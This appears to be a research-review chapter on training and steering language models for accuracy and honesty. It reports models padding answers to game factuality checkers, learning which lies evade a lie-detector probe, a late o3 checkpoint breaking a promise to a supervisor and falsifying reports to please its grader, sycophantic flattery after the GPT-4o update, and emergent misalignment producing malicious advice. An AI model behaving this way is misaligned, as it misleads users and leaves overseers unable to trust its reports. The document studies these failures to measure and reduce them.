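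By 2025 researchers were using claim checks as the reward in reinforcement learning, and models soon learned to exploit them. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) describe asking an early version of their model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The table shows the results of training Llama 3.1 8B with different rewards, averaged over six sets of questions. The last column reports GPT-4o's comparison of each answer with the original model's.

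| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Share of claims supported | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| The same, plus a bonus for more supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share supported, plus a bonus for a better answer overall | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The model in the third row was the most accurate but gave the worst answers, because it padded its replies with true statements that had little to do with the question. The reward in the last row also used a language model to compare each answer with one from a reference model, which stopped the padding. Training on preference pairs reached almost the same accuracy, 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers only 37.8% of the time.

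Even the best of these models left nearly a third of its claims unsupported. All the accuracy figures came from automatic checking, though the researchers used different models for checking in training and in testing.

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, points out that padding can also defeat a penalty on false claims. If 2 of an answer's 10 claims are false, adding 10 true but trivial ones cuts the error rate from 20% to 10% without correcting anything. The model's developers gave claims different weights to make padding less effective. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) instead rewards the model for covering a list of the information that a good answer to that particular question should contain.

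Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, removed partial credit. An answer earned a reward of 1 if a checker found nothing in it that contradicted the documents retrieved for that question, and 0 otherwise. On Qwen3 8B, this cut the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%. The share was 53.4% with preference training and 60.9% with supervised fine-tuning. The trained model's biographies had far fewer claims (13.6 instead of 30.0) but almost as many correct ones (8.6 instead of 8.8). Its score on a test of general helpfulness stayed about the same, while a reward based on the share of supported claims lowered that score from 54.7 to 42.2.

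This reward can favour very short answers, because they contain little that a document could contradict. When the researchers did too little to keep the model close to the original, it began to write brief, uninformative replies. The checker also looks only for contradictions, so an invented detail that no document mentions does not lower the reward. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still used this method and one based on the share of supported claims as its two reinforcement learning baselines.

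### Training to abstain

The simplest reward for teaching a model to abstain gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the scoring rule from the first section with t = 0.5, where the penalty is 0.5/0.5 = 1 point. Under this rule, answering earns more on average than abstaining only when the answer has a more than 50% chance of being right.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train two small models to answer questions, both from memory alone and with retrieved documents. They trained on one set of questions and tested on four. The prompt already allowed "I don't know" before training, so the changes in the table are in addition to any effect of that permission.

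| Model, per 100 questions | Wrong | Right | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, from memory | 53.1 → 20.5 | 32.1 → 31.0 | 14.8 → 48.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 54.1 → 18.8 | 37.7 → 44.4 | 8.2 → 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, from memory | 61.4 → 12.9 | 22.7 → 18.6 | 15.9 → 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with documents | 46.5 → 14.6 | 38.6 → 37.6 | 14.9 → 47.8 |

Three of the four lost some right answers. The largest loss was about four per 100 questions, alongside 48 fewer wrong answers. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B had less room to improve. With documents, its wrong answers fell from 28.6 to 21.0 per 100, and it lost no right ones.

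The models still answered too often on hard questions. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B, answering from memory, gave 8.2 right and 16.0 wrong answers per 100 questions. About a third of its answers were right, well below the bar of one half.

If abstaining earns a reward of a instead of 0, with 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues tried a = 0.5, which sets this threshold at 75%, and concluded that a = 0 works better. But they judged the result by right answers minus wrong ones, which assumes a threshold of 50%. On the set they used for this test, the model trained with a = 0 got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong, and the one trained with a = 0.5 got 50.5% right and 15.8% wrong. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong answer loses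 3, the first model scores −1.6 per 100 questions and the second 3.1. A provider that worries about wrong tax deadlines should prefer the second.

The quality of the marking matters as much as the reward. When Wei and colleagues used a simple rule instead of a language model to mark answers, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. A rule that marks correct answers wrong because of their wording would have this effect, since abstaining would be the only safe choice.

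Each of these models has one confidence bar built in. A provider might prefer to state the bar in the prompt, say 50% for a pub quiz and 90% for tax questions. An earlier attempt to train a model to follow a stated bar set a different penalty for each one, but the model behaved the same whatever bar the prompt gave. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this failure to a step in the standard version of GRPO, which subtracts the average reward and then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

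Suppose two of four answers are right and two are wrong. At a bar of 50%, the rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the adjusted scores are also 1, 1, −1 and −1. At a bar of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the rewards are 1, 1, −9 and −9. The average is now −4 and the standard deviation is 5. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between the two bars, so the adjusted scores are again 1, 1, −1 and −1.

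He and colleagues left out the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds during training, to stop the largest penalties from dominating. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the abstention rate of their version of Qwen3 4B rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The small open models that Moon tested had hardly reacted to the threshold in the prompt, so training can teach models to respond to it.

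Still, the 81% average is short of 90%, and results on obscure facts were much worse. On a version of SimpleQA, the accuracy of the larger 30-billion-weight model fell short of the requested level by 37 percentage points on average. That is roughly 9% accuracy on the questions it chose to answer, against 8.3% when it had to answer everything. The model had learned to abstain on mathematics problems it couldn't solve, but on obscure facts its abstentions barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

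### Training a model to report on itself

Training can also target honesty. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to follow its answer with a separate report on whether it had complied with its instructions. A judge model scored the report only for accuracy, so hiding a fault did not raise the score.

The reports improved, although GPT-5 Thinking had already confessed fairly well without this training. The training probably made the reports more thorough without making the model more honest. When OpenAI's researchers looked for reports that deliberately left out misbehaviour, they found none before or after training.

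One of their experiments is more encouraging. A model had to write lines with a set number of words, and a weak judge checked the result. The training put pressure on the model to mislead the judge, and it learned to do so, but the rate at which it confessed to missing the word count rose to nearly 100%. The researchers didn't run the same training without confessions, so the confession training may not fully explain the honest confessions.

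Whether such training carries over to new situations seems to depend on whether the model would have lied in the training examples. If it already answers a question honestly, rewarding an honest answer corrects nothing. Li and colleagues, in *Teaching LLMs to Self-Report Their Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to answer falsely half of the time and always admit it when asked. A version of the training without the false answers had almost no effect on later tests. Before training, the model had already answered all of that version's follow-up questions honestly.

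In Anthropic's comparison of honesty methods, training against actual dishonesty raised the honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five unfamiliar settings, including three with models that researchers had trained to lie. Giving the model a special section of its output for honest statements did not raise the rate further. A provider therefore has to find situations in which its assistant lies, for example with pressure prompts like those in the MASK benchmark, before it can train the assistant not to lie. This training does not correct the tax deadline, because a model that has learned only the old date is not lying when it gives that date.

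### Letting a lie detector label the data

People who label training data can miss lies, and may prefer them to an unwelcome truth. A probe on the model's internal activity could flag these lies, but training would then reward any lie that the probe misses. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested whether training with such a probe makes a model more honest or teaches it to evade the probe.

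*Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary from the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers built a set of 65,000 conversations, each with a true answer and a false one. In one, the system prompt tells an assistant that its app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The researchers trained a probe on 5% of the conversations and used it to label the rest. Simulated labellers valued a lie the probe missed at 2 points, the truth at 1 and a lie it caught at −1. They therefore preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, but preferred the truth to a detected lie 88% of the time.

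With GRPO, how often the trained Llama 3.1 8B lied depended heavily on the share of lies the probe detected during labelling. The model lied in under 25% of its answers when the probe had detected more than 80% of lies, but in more than 85% when the probe had detected 60 to 70%, and the probe missed almost all of the lies in that second case.

The models must have learned which kinds of lie the probe tends to miss. If they couldn't tell which lies it would catch, a lie would earn 2(1 − h) − h = 2 − 3h points on average, where h is the probe's hit rate. That is more than the 1 point for telling the truth only when h is below one third, but the models lied at hit rates twice that high. With a better probe, the training data contained too few undetected lies for the models to learn to evade it.

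Keeping the model close to the original, which was honest, also helped. The parameter β controls how strongly training does this. With a probe that detected about 68% of lies, increasing β from 0 to 0.5 cut the share of deceptive answers from as much as 95% to as little as 25%. When β was very low, the model's lies became formulaic, beginning "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest". With a probe that detected about 90% of lies, β mattered much less.

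DPO was safer than GRPO. Its models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic hit rates, and never more than 65%. DPO trains on fixed pairs of answers, so the models couldn't try many lies and reinforce the ones that got the highest reward.

Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, training with DPO or a similar method, strongly constraining the model to stay close to an honest one, and keeping a second detector that isn't used for labelling. The first condition is the hardest to meet. They trained and used their probe on the same kind of lie, whereas the detectors that Hopkins and colleagues tested did much worse on unfamiliar lies. Cundy and Gleave also used small models and counted an answer as deceptive only if it contradicted the facts in the prompt.

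*Features as Rewards* (2026) reported a better result from a related experiment, which used probes to reward a model for making fewer unsupported claims. After training, the probes still worked on the trained model's own activity, so the model didn't seem to have learned to hide its errors from them, though the paper checked this in only one training run.

### Teaching the model a new fact

Supervised fine-tuning on the answer "31 May" is the obvious way to retrain for the new deadline, but training a model on facts it lacks can make it hallucinate more. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on the correct answers to a set of questions, its rate of wrong answers on other questions from the same collection rose from 48.1% to 75.7%.

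This probably happens because the model learns a general habit as well as the fact. If nothing it has already learned points to "31 May", the example teaches it that date, and also teaches it to give a specific answer to such questions. It then does the same for questions whose answers it was never taught. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cite several earlier studies with similar findings, which are one reason they trained on the model's own answers instead of reference texts.

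The numbers only partly fit this explanation. Before the fine-tuning, Qwen abstained on 21.3% of the questions, and afterwards on none. That accounts for most of the 27.6-point rise in wrong answers. The other 6.3 points came from questions it used to get right. The training examples gave answers without reasoning, which may have caused some of the lost accuracy. In the same experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, the score on school mathematics fell from 83.0% to 16.3%, as if the model had stopped working through the steps.

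One remedy is to find out first which questions the model can't answer. Wei and colleagues had a model answer each training question 256 times, and if it was never right, they changed the target answer to "I don't know". When Qwen answered from memory, fine-tuning on these examples cut its wrong answers from 61.4% to 11.3% across the four test sets, but also cut its right answers from 22.7% to 9.8%. The reward for abstaining worked better because it kept adjusting to what the model could answer during training. Neither method would teach the model the new deadline.

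### Data, computing and time

The experiments are fairly small. In the study by He and colleagues, the model went through 30,000 examples five times. Wei and colleagues trained on eight H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip for AI. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues needed only 7,000 questions, written by another model, but used 72 H100s for the reinforcement learning: 32 for training, 8 for generating answers and 32 for checking claims. At an illustrative $3 per chip per hour, 72 chips would cost about $5,200 a day.

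Checking the answers is a large part of the work. Four answers to each of 4,000 questions make 16,000 to check. Professional fact-checkers take about nine minutes to check one short biography, at a cost of about $4. At that rate, checking all the answers by hand would take 2,400 hours and cost $64,000. The automatic checker that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues started from took about two minutes per answer, or 533 hours if it checked them one at a time. They reduced this to less than five seconds per answer, or about 22 hours in total.

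Most of these models have 4 to 8 billion weights. The models behind leading commercial assistants are probably far larger and so cost much more to retrain. The provider also has to test the whole model again before releasing it. But a retrained model costs nothing extra per answer, while claim checking adds a cent or two each time. For a habit that affects millions of answers, such as guessing instead of abstaining, retraining can easily be cheaper.

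Retraining makes little sense for one changed deadline, which a new page in the search index can correct in minutes. The provider would need enough examples to outweigh years of documents that give the old date, 30 June. The examples would also need many different wordings, because users ask things like "how many weeks do I have left?" The provider would then have to check that the model hadn't started giving the new date, 31 May, for other forms.

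## How retraining changes behaviour nobody meant to change

Developers would probably test for errors closely related to what they were training, such as a model that starts giving 31 May as the deadline for every form. Other side effects appear in behaviour that has little to do with the training data. The best-documented case in a released assistant is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT flatter its users.

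### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tests many small changes to a model's training separately, then combines them into one update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a reply.

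OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally showed no problem with the new model's behaviour. The company also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before release said that it "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for some time, but the company had no release test for it. It released the model because users had responded well.

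The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Some users therefore had the faulty model for up to five days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

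Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on the longer account, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers. The A/B test was especially unlikely to catch this fault because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the new reward signal had trained the model to give answers they like. Still, a complaint that a model seems "slightly off" is hard to act on when every number looks good. A dedicated sycophancy test would probably have helped more than bolder testers.

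OpenAI promised to add such a test. It also said that hallucination, deception and personality problems could now block a release, even if the only evidence was an imperfect measurement or a tester's judgement. Until then it had mostly used its tests for hallucination and deception to track progress. It planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some updates early, and it promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

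OpenAI's tentative explanation is that the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs signal probably made this worse. OpenAI doesn't compare the model with one trained without the thumbs signal, so its account doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy came from that signal.

### How harmless changes can add up

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user insists that the tax deadline is still 30 June. The main reward mostly measures quality, and the approval reward predicts whether the user will click thumbs-up.

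| Answer | Main reward | User approval |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate: "It has moved to 31 May" | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Flattering: "You're right, well remembered" | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Let w be the share of the total weight that approval carries. The accurate answer then scores

0.9 × (1 − w) + 0.4 × w = 0.9 − 0.5w,

and the flattering answer scores

0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.6 + 0.3w.

The flattering answer scores higher when 0.6 + 0.3w > 0.9 − 0.5w. This simplifies to 0.8w > 0.3, or w > 0.375. So training favours flattery once approval carries more than 37.5% of the weight.

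Suppose approval's weight, w, starts at 10%, and three teams each propose a change that adds another 10 percentage points. Each team tests its own change at w = 20%, where the accurate answer beats the flattering one by 0.80 to 0.66. With all three changes, w is 40% and the flattering answer leads by 0.72 to 0.70, a problem none of the teams would have seen in its own test.

A lead of 0.02 sounds too small to matter, but training applies it again and again. In the standard version of GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation can make even so small a lead count as much as a large one. (OpenAI's account doesn't name the algorithm it used.)

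The example also suggests why ordinary tests can miss the change. If the user has no opinion about the deadline, the accurate answer is likely to score higher on both rewards, and so have the higher total however they are weighted. A model could therefore keep its score on plain factual questions while giving in much more often to users who disagree.

### Training for warmth

Training a model to sound warmer can make it less accurate, even when the training doesn't reward user approval. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o write warmer versions of the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, with instructions to preserve the exact meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on these rewritten replies: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

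They tested each model before and after on trivia, common misconceptions, medical exam questions and disinformation. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. After the warmth training, errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. Allowing for differences between models and tests, the average increase was 7.4 points. (The paper's abstract gives 10 to 30 points, well above this average for plain questions.)

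The gap between the warm models and the originals also depended on what users added to the question. When users stated a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after asking for the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. When users said they were sad, it was 11.9 points higher.

Fine-tuning can damage a model in many ways, so Ibrahim and colleagues looked for other explanations for the increase in errors. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length still left an increase of 7.0 points. They refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their scores hardly changed on standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, except that Llama 3.1 8B fell 8.6 points in general knowledge. A provider relying on those tests would have approved at least four of the five models.

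The most useful check was to train three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. So fine-tuning by itself did not cause the warm models' extra errors, though the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth. One possible reason for the extra errors is that people often soften or avoid unwelcome truths when they are being kind, so a model trained on human writing learns the two habits together.

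The result shows that a provider can't assume it can change an assistant's tone without affecting its accuracy, even when it keeps the facts in its training data unchanged. It doesn't show that every friendly assistant is less accurate, because the models date from 2024 and their training was much simpler than that of a large provider, whose training might reward accuracy and warmth together.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

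In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, and 6% of its answers to a set of 48 fixed in advance. The lower figure better indicates how common the behaviour was.

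When the training data presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, which suggests that the flaws alone don't cause it. One explanation is that training makes the model more like the kind of author who would write such answers. Someone who secretly gives people unsafe code is probably malicious in other ways, unlike a teacher who shows it to students.

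In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed that training on false advice can have the same effect as training on flawed code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and personal finance. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Subtle mistakes, which are harder to spot when checking training data by eye, led to slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced the effect in the reasoning model o3-mini.

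A few wrong tax deadlines in the training data are unlikely to cause misalignment. In experiments that mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or 75% of the code. But Wang and colleagues found that with only 5% bad examples, the model's internal activity associated with toxic fictional characters had already increased, even though behavioural tests found no misalignment.

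The source of the data matters too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned on human-written web documents about villains and domination. This did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model had derived from the documents did. The result is only partly reassuring, because developers now take many of their training examples from other models.

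A provider also cannot rely solely on screening training data. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Learning to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader usually scores the model's answers. As long as the grader rewards correct answers, a model that aims for correct answers behaves the same as one that aims for whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

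The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run trained the model's abilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The first copy's documents stated, for example, that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy writes code in the style its documents described as the grader's preference, the model is following the grader over the leadership.

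The researchers could have put the preferences in a prompt instead, but a capable model might have recognised the prompt as a test or not believed it.

Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 followed the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the documents put the grader in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. When the documents put those other parties in conflict with each other, the results changed much less between versions. The model had therefore become more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to instructions in general.

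Preferences about quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment to test the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed this. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

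| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A tester who saw only the 9% rate might have concluded that the model was honest. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

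These results come from a single training run, mostly on short coding tasks. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase was smaller and, for some pairings, uncertain. Safety training might have reduced the effect in the version of o3 that OpenAI released. But the researchers also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat on coding problems. On one style preference, its average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

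The automatic claim checkers that developers use to train models for accuracy are also graders. If a checker's documents still give the old tax deadline of 30 June, a model that has learned to give answers the checker accepts may give that date even when its input includes the tax office's page with the new deadline.

### Measuring and reducing the damage

Developers can reply that testing revealed all these effects, and that they can reduce an effect once they know about it. Some of the best evidence for this comes from work on emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on just 120 examples of secure code, which cut its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same number of examples of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removing a small part of the model's internal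 activity throughout fine-tuning prevented the problem, lowering the rate from 27.7% to zero.

But a low score may mean only that the test no longer triggers the behaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues that tested several common remedies, including mixing in harmless data and training on good examples afterwards. The treated models passed general tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training data. Providers therefore need to test a repaired model on prompts like those in that data.

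Researchers have measured sycophancy more than any other side effect in current models, and the results depend heavily on the length of the conversation. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that three recent models scored at or close to 0% on a set of short sycophancy tests, and interprets this as a sign that the tests have become too easy. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested longer conversations by having a language model play a user who is sure of something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. This user never gave in and had to bring a new argument each time. The table shows how often four commercial models had endorsed the falsehood after 5, 10 and 25 exchanges, on 100 questions.

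| Model | 5 exchanges | 10 exchanges | 25 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |

These figures include the 2 to 8% of cases in which the model failed to state the correct position in its first answer. Few people would argue about traffic lights for 25 messages, so the last column is closer to a worst case than to normal use. When a model gave in and the researchers could read its reasoning, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89% of the cases they analysed, so more factual training would not fix those.

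*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used more ordinary conversations, in which a simulated user who wants agreement, praise or support for a bad decision sends five messages. With a basic system prompt, eight leading models failed in between 26.2% (Grok 4.6) and 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of 390 scenarios. About two thirds of the failures were mild. Nearly all the failures came after the first reply, which helps explain why short tests find so few.

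The researchers also counted cold or dismissive replies in a separate set of 110 scenarios. They then tried one prompt that put accuracy first and another that asked for both accuracy and appropriate warmth.

| Model and system prompt | Sycophantic | Cold or dismissive |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, basic | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% |
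| GPT-6 Astra, basic | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

This is a much larger improvement than Shi and colleagues got from prompts on two small models from 2024. That suggests newer models follow such instructions better, although the tests also differ. A repair can also have side effects, as when the accuracy-first prompt made Gemini dismissive towards people. A provider that measured only sycophancy would choose that prompt and might not notice the change.

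Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and, where only one made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fail, kept that one. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often these models flatter real users. They also adjusted the combined prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. A language model did the scoring, and its agreement with human labels was good but far from perfect.

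There is less evidence that retraining has solved the problem. Anthropic reported in 2026 that sycophancy was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. That may well be true. Tang and colleagues did not test Sonnet 4.6, so their results can't contradict it, but Sonnet 5 still gave in on most of their questions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that all the models it tested leaned towards supporting the user, with no significant change since 2024. Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that no training-stage fix is established yet, and cite studies in which models trained on carefully filtered data were still sycophantic.

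The researchers advise against using their automatic judge as a reward signal to train sycophancy away, because the model would learn to satisfy that judge's interpretation of ten rules, and the score would no longer reliably measure how the model treats people. As with lie detectors, a provider needs to keep a second judge out of the training to check whether the training worked.

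## Steering a model's internal activity, and how the methods compare

Retraining changes a model's weights, which also alters behaviour that nobody meant to change. In activation steering, the provider's software adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity while it answers, without changing the weights. The effect ends as soon as the software stops adding the numbers.

### Adding a direction

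A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers (thousands in a large model), which the next layer uses to calculate new lists. Steering changes the lists at one or more layers, in four steps.

1. Researchers collect pairs of texts, such as a truthful and an untruthful answer to the same question.
2. They run the model on each text and record its activity at a chosen layer, for instance as an average over the tokens of the answer.
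3. They average the activity for the truthful texts and subtract the average for the untruthful ones. The difference is a direction, v.
4. While the model answers a user, the software replaces the activity h for each token with

h' = h + a·v,

where a sets the strength of the push.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token. Two truthful texts give (4, 6) and (6, 6), which average (5, 6). Two untruthful texts give (1, 2) and (3, 2), which average (2, 2). The direction is then v = (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4). If a token in a new answer has the activity (2, 3), steering with a = 1 moves it to (5, 7), near the truthful examples. With a = 0.5 it moves half as far, to (3.5, 5). The later layers work from the altered numbers, which makes some words more likely and others less likely.

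The direction contains every consistent difference between the two sets of text, including differences unrelated to truth. If the truthful examples are longer or more cautious, adding v will also make answers longer or more cautious.

Steering also can't give a model a fact it doesn't have. If a model has the tax office's new page in its input but its system prompt tells it to hide the change, steering it towards honesty might get it to say 31 May. If the model has only learned 30 June, steering could at most get it to admit doubt.

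### Fewer false answers or fewer answers

Kenneth Li and colleagues published an early version of steering, inference-time intervention (ITI), in 2023. Each layer of a model contains attention heads, the parts that bring in information from earlier tokens. ITI trains a simple classifier on each head's activity, picks the heads whose classifiers best separate true from false answers, and adds a direction to the activity of those heads only. Li and colleagues tested it mainly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

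Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, reran ITI on six small open models from 2023 and 2024 and compared it with their own method, also called IDEEA. Their method sorts the truthful and untruthful examples into clusters and pairs them up, which gives several directions instead of one. For each new token, it uses the direction that best matches the current activity. The table converts the results for three of the models into answers per 100 questions. An uninformative answer is one like "I have no comment". Rows may not add up to exactly 100.

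| Model and method | True and informative | Uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unsteered | 57 | 37 | 6 |
| Llama 2 7B, ITI | 51 | 45 | 4 |
| Llama 2 7B, IDEEA | 79 | 15 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B, unsteered | 69 | 21 | 11 |
| Llama 3 8B, ITI | 68 | 28 | 5 |
| Llama 3 8B, IDEEA | 82 | 12 | 7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, unsteered | 28 | 61 | 11 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ITI | 46 | 44 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B, IDEEA | 57 | 37 | 6 |

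On Llama 2, ITI removed two false answers and six useful ones per 100. In Wang and colleagues' breakdown, outright refusals fell from 36.5% to 30.6% of answers, while uninformative answers of all kinds rose from 37.0% to 45.1%. The model seems to have become vaguer instead of refusing more often, which doesn't quite fit their description of a collapse into refusals. On Gemma 2 2B, ITI made the model much more informative, so a provider can't predict its effect on one model from its effect on another.

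IDEEA raised the share of true and informative answers by an average of 34.2% relative to the unsteered models. About half of that average comes from Gemma 2 2B, whose score doubled from a very low starting point, and the other five models gained about 20% on average. Most of the improvement came from the models giving more informative answers. Across all six models, the share of informative answers rose by about 12 percentage points, while the share of false answers fell by only about 3 points, the same drop as with ITI.

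A gain on TruthfulQA may also not carry over to ordinary use. Wang and colleagues took their directions from one half of the questions and tested them on the other half, so the examples they used to find the directions closely resembled the test. The questions are about misconceptions, where a model often has the right answer but its training data also contained the wrong one many times. Users who ask about a new deadline or an obscure person need facts that the model may not have. The scores are also a poor measure of honesty because, as Ren and colleagues point out, TruthfulQA mostly measures a model's knowledge.

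For three of the models, other researchers had published lists of interpretable features, which are directions in the model's internal activity, each with a description of what it seems to represent. Steering with the features that appeared to be about truth lowered the score on all three models.

### Steering towards honesty

Newer work aims at honesty and uses larger models. For *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios in which the model is told in its system prompt that it made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user then asks about it. Each prompt has two versions, which differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. Matching the versions this closely keeps irrelevant differences out of the steering direction.

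The researchers then tested the direction on Llama 3.3 70B with new scenarios and had another model rate the answers for honesty from 0 to 100. With the dishonest instruction, the average was about 23, and steering raised it to between 62 and 77. With the honest instruction and no steering, it was about 93. A provider that has written a bad instruction should therefore correct it. Steering is more useful when the dishonesty comes from something the provider can't easily rewrite, such as the model's training.

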